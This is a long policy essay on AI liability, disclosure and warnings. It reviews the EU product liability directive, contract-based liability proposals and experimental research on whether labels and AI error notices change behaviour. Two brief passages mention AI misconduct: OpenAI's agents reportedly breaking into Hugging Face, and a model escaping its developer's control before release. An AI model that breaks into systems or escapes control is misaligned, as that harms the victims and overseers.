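| 1 | 63% | 39% | 99% |
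| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

When Nq is small, halving q roughly halves the chance of disaster, so the warning is well worth having. When Nq is 10, the same warning achieves almost nothing, because disaster is still almost certain when Nq is 5. A notice that changed the behaviour of 999 users in every 1,000 would be extraordinary, but removing the dangerous capability, or reliably blocking access to it, might reduce the risk that much.

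The calculation applies when a single person can cause the disaster and even one disaster would be unacceptable. If people can recover from each disaster, the number of disasters matters more than whether any occur. Going from ten house fires to five is a large improvement, even though the chance of at least one fire barely changes. The calculation also does not apply to a model that escapes its developer's control before release, because no user is involved whom a notice could influence.

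Warnings are also less effective because users differ. If users still act independently, we can replace Nq with the sum of their individual probabilities of causing a disaster. Suppose the sum is 1, with 0.9 coming from a few thousand people who want to cause harm and 0.1 from careless users. A warning that halves the risk from careless users but doesn't affect the malicious ones lowers the sum to 0.95 and the chance of disaster from 63% to 61%.

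Independence is the weakest assumption, because everyone uses the same model. If the model can't help with a weapon, none of its users will get that help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has this ability, and that Nq is 10 if it does and zero if it doesn't. The chance of disaster is then about 50%, and halving q lowers it only to 49.7%. Finding out whether the model has the ability before releasing it would be far more useful than halving q.

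A better argument for a modest warning is that it gives people more time to prepare. If disasters occur at random at an average rate of one a year, halving q extends the average wait for the first from one year to two. In the extra year, somebody might develop a vaccine or a better filter. But somebody has to use that time, and a company that regards the warning as the solution is less likely to do so.

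### Learning when the first accident is final

Product warnings usually improve after people get hurt, as they did for mismatched tyres, but that is too late if the first accident kills millions. Smaller incidents can supply some of the missing experience. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Small incidents help only if they happen before the large one, someone notices them, and they resemble it.

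In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when better information about the benefits will arrive later. Development is permanent, while preserving the area leaves both choices open. They showed that even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count the loss of that flexibility against developing now. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

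In an example with invented numbers, a developer can release a model now or test it for a year first. The model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it brings society benefits of 10 a year for two years. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a permanent loss of 100. Releasing now has a positive value of 8 on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100). But if a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth more, 9 on average (0.9 × 10), because the developer would release the model only if it was safe, and it would then bring one year of benefits.

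The answer changes if the developer can undo the harm. If a dangerous model did only 5 of damage before the developer withdrew it, releasing now would be worth 17.5 and waiting would be a mistake. The answer also changes if nobody learns anything during the year, because the developer would give up a year of benefits and gain no information.

Disclosure is most valuable here if it produces knowledge while the choice is still open. A transparency report published on release day comes late for that purpose, though how late depends partly on the kind of release. A developer can switch off a model that it hosts, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the model).

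Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, applied option value to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argued that governments should pay extra to keep options open when a harm may be irreversible, and should separately give special attention to catastrophic outcomes. He also pointed out that precautions can be irreversible too, since the money spent on them usually can't be recovered.

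Delay can cause financial losses and deaths, and the deaths are irreversible too. If a model would speed up the search for a cancer drug, some patients may die because a year of testing delayed the drug. In the example above, raising the annual benefit from 10 to 12 makes immediate release the better choice, by 11.6 to 10.8. An irreversible harm therefore doesn't justify a delay by itself, and anyone who wants a delay has to say what people will learn from it. A larger possible loss greatly strengthens the case for waiting. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, releasing now would be better than waiting only if the annual benefit exceeded 111.

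### Warnings and safe design in American law

The preference for prevention in American product law developed through cases involving much more ordinary accidents. In the exploding-tyre case, the Texas Supreme Court followed a rule from comment l to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998).

In one of the comment's illustrations, a worker loses his balance on the back step of a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. The warning was adequate, but the worker can still try to prove that the design was defective, because no warning can stop a person from slipping, and a guard over the blade might have prevented the injury.

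Howard Latin made the psychological case for this rule in *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994). He attacked the older rule's assumption that people will heed an adequate warning. Sensible people forget what they have read, concentrate on the job in front of them, misjudge risks, and meet far more warnings than they can absorb. Manufacturers can predict these failures about as well as they can predict that metal will wear out, so Latin thought they should design products to allow for such failures where they can.

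The main objection is that requiring safer designs burdens careful users who don't need the protection. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents also obstructs toxicologists, while a warning does not. The Restatement requires only a *reasonable* alternative design, so a court can weigh the inconvenience to toxicologists. But a seller cannot avoid the comparison between designs by printing a warning.

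Law professor Lauren Willis extends the argument to fine print in *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease*, her review in The Regulatory Review of a book by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They consider mandated disclosure a failed form of regulation. Willis agrees that it fails but blames the underlying law, which lets firms use disclosure to take away people's rights. A firm that makes thousands of sales gains from drafting every clause carefully, while a customer who makes many small purchases never gains from reading them all. She concludes that warnings should not give firms legal immunity for defective products. That would rule out a trade like SB 3444's, in which the documents need not even reach the person who gets hurt.

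The Restatement's examples and Latin's argument mostly concern people who make mistakes, whereas a terrorist can understand the terms of use and deliberately violate them. Whether the developer is liable in that case depends largely on whether the misuse was foreseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to disagree, as they have over gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings. They also note that developers' acknowledgements of serious misuse would help show that it was foreseeable.

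### What a contract can do for a stranger

Under ordinary contract law, two parties cannot sign away the rights of a third. But in the nineteenth century, courts generally allowed people to sue over a dangerous product only if they had a contract with its seller. Lawfare's history of product liability credits *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York decision, with dismantling that rule and opening the way to negligence claims against manufacturers. A bystander can now sue a developer without having a contract with it, and a liability cap in the developer's contract with someone else does not limit the bystander's claim.

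Dean Ball, who wrote the private-governance paper, still thinks safety advocates underrate contracts. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2025, he proposed contracts as an alternative to lawsuits. AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, with terms that reflect the risk. A florist automating routine work might get a generous promise of compensation, while a hospital might get a much less generous one. The contract could also include payments to third parties. Lawmakers could set minimum terms and would probably have to require something like a model card so that customers could judge the risk. Developers who took part would get protection from tort claims.

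In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that bystanders have no duty to make a contract with anyone, and that the terms they would accept depend on what they could win in court without a contract. Another accepted contracts for harm to users but asked who would pay when a system hurts a stranger in a way its user could not have foreseen, or when a malicious user has no money. Ball replied on Hyperdimensional that contracts "absolutely can help with some kinds of third party harms". He added that advocates discuss almost nothing but bystanders, while businesses and their insurers need answers about everyday risks.

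Ball is right that a contract can promise compensation to someone who never signed it, as a driver's insurance does for an injured pedestrian. But the contract can't take away the pedestrian's own right to sue, and Ball accepts that his system would need a statute. A developer and a hospital have reason to set aside money for strangers because strangers can sue them. If a statute removed those lawsuits, both would save money by setting aside less, and strangers' protection would depend almost entirely on the minimum terms that lawmakers imposed.

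The disagreement is smaller for catastrophes, because Ball says his contracts probably do not cover them. His example is a pharmaceutical company that accidentally starts a pandemic while using an AI scientist, and he suggests collective insurance or technical standards for such cases. Ball's later paper instead proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, check that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers who opted in would gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This would be much more demanding than SB 3444, because someone other than the developer would have to be satisfied. But victims of misuse would still lose claims in exchange for a certificate they had no part in negotiating, and its value to them would depend on how strict the certifiers were.

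### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product. In the preamble, legislators listed AI systems among their examples and wrote that AI providers count as manufacturers, even when customers use the software over the internet. This conflicts with the remark in Ball's essay on contracts that Europe's new liability rules for software exclude AI. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A chatbot already on the market before the new rules apply stays under the old directive, but a sufficiently large update can bring it under the new one.

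The directive imposes liability without fault. Any natural person who suffers death, injury or certain other damage from a defective product can claim, so a bystander has the same right as a customer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its labelling, but according to the preamble, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, a problem Latin also raised.

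This is close to the American position on warnings, although the test is different. An American plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, while a European plaintiff can argue from the level of safety the public is entitled to expect. A European plaintiff suing over a frontier model would therefore not have to propose an alternative design, but nobody yet knows how much safety the public is entitled to expect from such a model.

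Article 15 prevents both contract terms and national laws from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person. OpenAI's $100 cap would therefore not protect it from claims by Europeans injured by a defective chatbot. It also seems that a member state could not block these claims by passing a law like SB 3444.

The directive's rules on evidence closely resemble Grossman's apple example. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company can prove otherwise. The law therefore requires the judge to treat silence as bad news, whether or not any customer would have been suspicious. Judges can take measures to keep trade secrets confidential, so the evidence need not become public.

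A developer that did not know about a danger may still be liable. The preamble makes a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Yet Article 11 provides a defence if the developer proves that the defect was undiscoverable given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Because the standard is what science could have discovered, a company does not gain the defence by skipping an available test. This reduces the temptation not to test that Polinsky and Shavell identified. However, a frontier model's most alarming behaviour may be something no existing test would have found, and the defence could then apply.

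The directive also has limits in a catastrophe. It does not compensate businesses, and it cannot make a bankrupt developer pay, though member states may set up compensation schemes for that case. If a malicious user and a defect together cause the damage, the user's part does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim must still establish the defect.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Stanciuc quotes the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari, who opposed more regulation and thought the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. The product directive is weakest there, because a developer can escape liability by proving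 that it never placed the model on the market or put it into service.

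## Experiments on whether warnings change behaviour

Theory can suggest when a warning should help, but experiments are needed to measure how many people heed it. Researchers show a warning to randomly chosen people and compare their behaviour with that of people who didn't see it. They have done this for decades with cigarettes, chemicals and alcohol, and more recently with AI systems. In these experiments, warnings change behaviour more than a sceptic might expect, especially when they explain how to use something safely. The evidence that warnings work is weakest for general notices that an AI system can make mistakes.

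### The best case for warnings

The broadest evidence comes from *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis that statistically combines 243 results from 66 earlier articles. Its lead author, Purmehdi, gives a longer account of the same work in *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (2016).

Purmehdi and his co-authors separated labels that ask people to cut down or stop, such as those on cigarettes, from labels that explain safe use, such as those that say to wear gloves when handling a chemical. They estimated the average effect of each kind at five stages, from noticing the label to acting on it.

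| Stage | Labels on cutting down or stopping | Labels on safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .32 | .35 |
| Comprehension | .37 | .29 |
| Recall | .31 | .32 |
| Judgement | .22 | .21 |
| Behaviour | .18 | .39 |

The numbers are correlations, written r. An r of 0 means that the label made no difference, and an r of 1 means that everyone who saw the label behaved safely and no one else did. If half the participants see a label and half of all participants behave safely, an r of .18 means that 59% of those who saw the label behaved safely, against 41% of those who didn't. An r of .39 means a split of about 70% to 30%, which is a substantial effect for something as inexpensive as a label.

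Purmehdi gives three reasons why safe-use labels change behaviour more than warnings against using a product at all. The danger is usually immediate and believable, since a chemical splash burns at once, while a smoker may never get cancer. People can also follow the advice and keep the benefit of the product, for example by wearing gloves to handle a chemical, whereas obeying a cigarette warning means giving up the cigarette. Finally, users can take a warning against a product as criticism of themselves, and may respond by defending the habit.

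These reasons are plausible, but Purmehdi proposed them after seeing the results and did not test them separately. The two kinds of label also tend to appear on different products. Cigarettes and alcohol are addictive, so addiction may explain much of the gap. Purmehdi suggests giving sugary drinks something closer to a safe-use label, such as one stating how long a person must run to burn off the sugar.

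OpenAI's advice to "check important info" looks like a safe-use label, because people can follow it and keep using the chatbot. But users may never discover that an answer was wrong, whereas they would feel a chemical splash. By Purmehdi's reasoning, the notice should be less effective than an instruction to wear gloves.

The effects behind these averages also varied with the type of warning and the social setting. Compared with no label, labels had an effect of r = .24 across all outcomes. Frightening pictures had an effect of .23, while pictures that merely caught the eye had almost none (.03). Warnings that people had also encountered in advertising or other promotional material had the largest effect (.49), but this figure is based on only six results. In one experiment, the presence of a silent accomplice of the researchers changed people's compliance with a warning.

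In the meta-analysis, field experiments had about the same average effect (.31) as laboratory experiments with an unwarned control group (.32). This is some evidence against the common objection that people in laboratory studies behave better because they know a researcher is watching. The evidence on whether warnings become less effective when repeated is much weaker. More frequent exposure had a small positive effect that could have been due to chance, and most of the studies looked only at very high or very low exposure.

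The figures for behaviour need more caution, because the researchers defined behaviour broadly. They counted whether people put on gloves or shook a bottle as instructed, but also people's intentions to buy a product, smokers' confidence that they could quit, and opinions on whether a label would encourage others to quit. Results also varied widely between studies. For behaviour overall, the plausible range for a single study's result ran from −.30 to .88, so a particular label might work very well, do nothing or backfire.

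### What people intend and what they do

Research on sugary drinks separates intentions from actions more clearly. Grummon and Hall (2020), in *Sugary drink warnings*, combined 23 experiments with a total of 16,241 participants. In some experiments people chose drinks in an imaginary shop, and in others they bought or consumed real ones.

Warnings reduced hypothetical purchases of sugary drinks by 0.32 standard deviations and real purchases and consumption by 0.17. This means that a person who saw a warning would choose less sugary drink than a person who did not about 59% of the time in the hypothetical tasks and about 55% of the time in the real ones, where 50% would mean no effect. On Purmehdi's scale, the effect on real behaviour is an r of about .08, less than half the .18 for the effect of labels on cutting down or stopping.

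The gap between hypothetical and real choices is uncertain, because the two figures come from different experiments and their margins of error overlap. But it fits the other results, since a warning can upset people a great deal without changing what most of them buy. The warnings had large effects on people's emotions (0.69) and on how much they thought about health (0.65), but much smaller effects on how healthy they believed the drinks to be (0.22) and how likely they thought disease was (0.15).

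A small effect on real purchases is still useful for public health, because if millions of people each drink slightly less sugar, some of them will avoid diabetes. A small effect is much less useful when a single failure would be catastrophic, as the many-users calculation showed.

*Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption of food* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 14 randomised trials of health warnings on food, soft drinks and alcohol, and found that people were 26% less likely to choose a product that carried one. If 50 people in 100 would normally pick a drink, about 37 would pick it with the label. Many of the choices were hypothetical, however, and only one trial measured how much people consumed. All the trials took place online or in a laboratory and measured the outcome immediately after a single exposure, so shoppers who see the same label every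 week for a year may respond differently.

UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 22,549 participants. Warnings about harm to health outperformed warnings about addiction on most measures, including intentions to quit. Grummon and Hall found that drink warnings naming a disease reduced hypothetical purchases about twice as much as warnings that the drink was high in sugar. Telling people how a product could harm them seems to work better than telling them what is in it. But the vaping results that UNC Hussman reports are about beliefs and intentions, and the drink purchases were hypothetical.

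Trials with smokers have followed people for longer. In a four-week trial in California and North Carolina, researchers put either pictorial or text-only warnings on the packs of 2,149 smokers, and more of those who got pictures tried to quit than those who got text. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a three-month trial with daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Graphic labels made these smokers view their cigarettes less favourably and think more about quitting, but they did not smoke less and were no more likely to quit.

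The trials may not conflict. The four-week trial recruited smokers in general, some of whom may have needed only a prompt to try quitting, and many attempts to quit fail. If Strong and colleagues had only asked smokers what they were thinking, the labels would have looked like a success. AI notices could also look successful without changing what users do if researchers judge them by whether users report being more careful.

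### When disclosure makes matters worse

Most of these experiments measure only how people respond to reading a warning, but disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high, which gave them a reason to mislead. The researchers had some of these advisers disclose the conflict of interest and let others keep quiet.

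Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more exaggerated advice than those who hid it. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they were worse off than if the conflict had not been disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once people had been warned, and may have exaggerated further because they expected their advice to be discounted.

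An AI developer could likewise feel freer to release a risky model once it has published the risks. Nobody has shown this experimentally, and a company has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider, unlike a volunteer in the jar-of-coins experiment. But an experiment that measures only how users respond to a disclosure would not detect this effect.

### General notices about AI errors

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle AI answers that may be false. It distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured the other two directly. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

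Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures to deploy, have "the weakest and most mixed effects". The conclusion is reasonable, though some of the experiments supporting it are less decisive than they appear.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested OpenAI's own wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses, read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis, and could then change their answer. Half the students also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it.

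This is a poor result for the notice, but as Kıyak and colleagues point out, the students were already ignoring most of the advice, so there was little reliance left to reduce. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out the notice halving or doubling the odds of a change. Because the researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, the experiment couldn't show whether the notice helps people reject plainly wrong advice.

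In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the same wording on people who were easier to persuade. Their first experiment divided 603 American participants into six groups. Most groups read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics that ChatGPT had written. One of these groups then saw the notice. Participants did a one-minute word puzzle and answered questions about economic policy and their trust in AI.

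The AI-written article swayed readers, and the notice did not measurably reduce its influence. The notice also had no significant effect on readers' trust in AI, although the evidence that trust stayed the same was weak. Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI systems produce biased and false statements. This lowered their general trust in AI, but the article still influenced them about as much. The experiment had no step for looking anything up, so it tested whether the notice made people doubt the article, not whether it would have led them to check it.

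*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best result for a general notice. The researchers gave 400 people two logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and two pictures of objects, such as jellybeans, whose number they had to estimate. Participants answered each question, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and answered again. The researchers made sure much of the advice was bad. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

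On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder rejected bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% for people who didn't. They also followed good advice slightly more often, 71% of the time against 66%. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but the difference on a measure combining the two was. If the reminder had simply made people distrust all advice, they would have followed good advice less often.

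The benefit did not extend to the picture task, and people with the reminder did not get significantly more logic questions right in the end. Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons across the tasks and interventions, so one or two results this strong could turn up by chance even if none of the interventions worked. Participants typically finished in under ten minutes and saw the reminder only four times. The researchers warn that its effect may fade as people get used to it.

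Some people may even find a disclaimer reassuring. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people, reports that some respondents took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which raised their confidence. The disclaimer's placement made no significant difference to how much it influenced them. The survey can't establish that disclaimers reassure people, but larger experiments could test this.

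Even training, a far stronger intervention than a one-line notice, doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians who got suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than those who got error-free suggestions. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

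### Cues that help people find a particular error

To catch an AI's mistakes, users need to know which answers to doubt, or at least have an easy way to check them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations and links to sources help. They gave 308 people obscure yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI that was right half the time, and then gave their own.

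| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though people clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. This is another perverse effect, since a developer might add explanations to help users spot bad reasoning. However, users were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

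The experiment used real, relevant sources, which chatbots don't always provide. Even so, 68% of people accepted the wrong answer when they had sources that could have corrected it. This figure would probably be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources are a modest improvement, but they leave many errors uncorrected.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried telling people where an AI fails. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a description of the AI's accuracy on types of item it often got wrong. The AI was right on only 20% or 40% of those types, compared with 95% of ordinary items.

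People who had the AI and these descriptions did better than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall in any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without descriptions. Blanchard and colleagues therefore go further than their results support when they credit the descriptions with improving error-checking and reliance in all three tasks.

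The clearest success involved two similar woodpeckers that the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, but those who also saw the description avoided this drop. Knowing when to ignore the AI was enough because they could look at the bird and judge for themselves.

Fake reviews are much harder for people to judge, and the descriptions did not help participants catch the flagged errors. The task had only two possible answers, so if an AI is right about a type of review only 20% of the time, anyone who always chooses the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. Participants evidently didn't do this. Overall accuracy in the review task rose mainly because people trusted the AI more on reviews without a description.

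In their second experiment, Spearing and colleagues tested an even more specific measure, correcting the false claim directly. Debunking the misleading article reduced its influence, and combining the correction with the earlier passage about AI's faults removed it entirely. But somebody has to know what is false before writing a correction, and by then a user may already have acted on the false claim.

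Specific cues have an advantage over general notices because checking takes effort. Suppose a chatbot gets 5 answers in 100 wrong, and each answer takes two minutes to check. A user who follows a general notice and checks everything spends 200 minutes finding five errors, or 40 minutes per error. If the chatbot instead flags ten answers, four of which are wrong, the user spends 20 minutes finding four errors, or five minutes per error. A user who ignores the general notice but checks the flagged answers may therefore be acting sensibly.

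The fifth error in this example has no flag, and the user may be less likely to notice it after learning to rely on the flags. People in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment relied on the AI more for items without a description. This helped them because the AI was nearly always right about those items, but it would harm them if the developer had failed to anticipate the most dangerous error.

A cue can also be specific without being informative. Bo and colleagues tested a version of the advice that highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability, though such words are not necessarily false. On the logic questions, people who saw the highlighting rejected more bad advice but also seemed to follow less of the good advice, and overall their judgement did not improve significantly. They also gained more confidence when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made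 the right one. The plain reminder worked better than the highlighting, so a cue has to be accurate as well as specific, and people need a way to act on it.

Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject of an answer to test whether people check it more carefully when they know the subject is risky. If they do, a medical chatbot might do better with a notice on its drug doses than with one on every page, but so far that is a guess.

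### Risks that no trial has measured

Researchers can test whether a warning makes people less likely to choose wrong answers or sugary drinks because these choices are common. Testing whether a warning prevents a rare catastrophe is much harder. Suppose each user has a one-in-100-million chance of causing one, and a warning halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a trial would need about 4.7 billion people with the warning and another 4.7 billion without it, more than the world's population. Such a trial would also be indefensible, since dozens of catastrophes would have to happen before anyone could compare the groups.

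None of these experiments studied people who wanted to cause harm. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for correct answers, and the medical students had good reason to want the right diagnosis. A person trying to make a weapon also wants correct answers, so a notice about mistakes could prompt that person to check the instructions more carefully. A threat to report misuse to the police might deter some people, but these experiments did not test such threats.

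The experiments also did not measure harm to third parties. Smokers, shoppers and people handling chemicals mostly protect themselves when they heed a label. Two of Purmehdi's reasons for the success of safe-use labels, the immediate danger and the better experience of using the product, depend on that self-interest. There is therefore reason to expect a weaker response when the danger falls on strangers. Some people at risk may not even see the label. Seth Noar, who worked on the vaping meta-analysis, gives the example of people sharing a vape at a party after its owner has thrown away the packaging.

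## Field data on whether users read, heed and approve

The people in those experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers usually put the warning in front of them. Customers at home can ignore a warning without anyone noticing. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

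### Whether a few readers can protect everyone else

Bakos and his co-authors wanted to test the informed-minority hypothesis, which holds that the few customers who read licence terms protect the many who don't. If a seller adds an unfair clause, the readers buy elsewhere. A seller that cannot tell readers from non-readers then has to offer everyone decent terms to keep the readers' business. Scholars and judges have used this argument against regulating fine print.

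The argument depends on how many customers read the terms. Suppose a seller makes $40 on each sale and can save $1 per customer by dropping a promise to fix faults. With 1,000 customers, dropping the promise saves about $1,000 and costs $40 for every reader who leaves, so the seller comes out ahead unless it loses about 25 customers. If only two customers read the clause, the seller loses at most $80 in sales profit, far less than it saves.

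Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), an earlier version of the study with a smaller sample, made a similar estimate for a real term, maintenance and support. It concluded that a seller would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer the term, and that this would probably still hold with ten or even a hundred times as many readers. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde set out the hypothesis in 1979 with a numerical example in which a third of buyers were informed.

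Other forces, especially concern for their reputation, may keep sellers honest. Shoppers in the 2009 version were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, perhaps because they relied on the larger companies' reputations. If chatbot users behave the same way, the best-known AI companies will have the smallest share of users who read their terms.

Making licence terms more prominent barely increased the share of shoppers who read them. The American Law Institute had recommended that online software sellers make buyers click "I agree" next to the licence, instead of leaving a link somewhere on the site. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) compared the two arrangements using a month of browsing by 47,399 households at 81 software retailers. Across six definitions of a shopping visit, requiring a click raised readership by an average of 0.36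 percentage points, or one extra reader for every 278 shoppers.

Even that small gain is doubtful. By far the largest of the six estimates depends on three readers among 205 buyers. After Marotta-Wurgler adjusted for differences between companies, products and shoppers, requiring a click had no clear effect on readership among people at the checkout, and slightly reduced it when shoppers were defined more broadly. She also counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for at least one second as a reader.

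Three of the retailers displayed the full licence in a box on the checkout page. The median visitor spent 65 seconds on that page, which also asked for a name, an address and card details. An average licence was about 2,300 words long and would take eight or nine minutes to read. To test its customers' attention, the software company PC Pitstop offered a possible reward to anyone who read a particular clause and got in touch. Four months passed before somebody claimed the $1,000 prize, according to *The No-Reading Problem* (2014).

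Skipping the licence may be rational. A person buying a $49 program will probably never need the clause on where to sue, and can't negotiate it. Marotta-Wurgler concluded that people don't read licences because they can expect little benefit from it, rather than because the text is hard to find. She suggested shorter contracts, standard labels or letter grades, and easier ways to get compensation afterwards. For a catastrophic risk, the benefit to any one reader is even lower, since most of the danger falls on other people.

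Consumer groups ran websites that flagged bad terms in software licences, but Marotta-Wurgler reports that none of the shoppers in a large sample visited one. Supporters of published safety frameworks might similarly expect journalists and researchers to read the frameworks on the public's behalf. The comparison is not exact, because a newspaper can reach customers who would never look up a watchdog's page.

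Browsing records show which pages people opened, but not whether the terms harmed them. Marotta-Wurgler says she has no evidence on whether the licences were unfair. Her earlier study found that companies that showed their terms only after payment did not have more one-sided terms. The browsing data are also from January 2007, though people have probably not become more likely to read contracts since then.

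### Medical disclaimers that disappeared

Fine print stays on the website, but a company that adds a warning by choice can drop it without telling anyone. This may have happened to medical disclaimers in AI answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, drawn from common internet searches, to models from five developers. They also asked models that can read images to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. They gave each model each item three times.

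On the medical questions, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model carried a disclaimer, compared with 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. These are the years developers released the models. The researchers ran all the tests in early 2025.

The decline looks real but is less smooth than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about medication. The 2024 average combines 57.2% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with 2.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure seems inconsistent with their detailed results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image-reading models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter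 of the other images. A simple average of the four models would be about 10%.

The measured rate of disclaimers also depends heavily on what counts as one. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, did count such advice. Four models answered 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3, which was tested in both studies, gave no disclaimers in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second told the patient explicitly or urgently to seek care.

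In all four models, the advice also became more urgent as the cases did. This seems more useful than "I am not a doctor", because it gives a worried person something to do. However, GPT-4o told most patients with low-urgency symptoms to see a professional, when self-care or waiting would have been reasonable. Someone who hears that about every rash may not take it seriously when a symptom is urgent. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample ranged from moderate to substantial. Neither study observed what patients did next.

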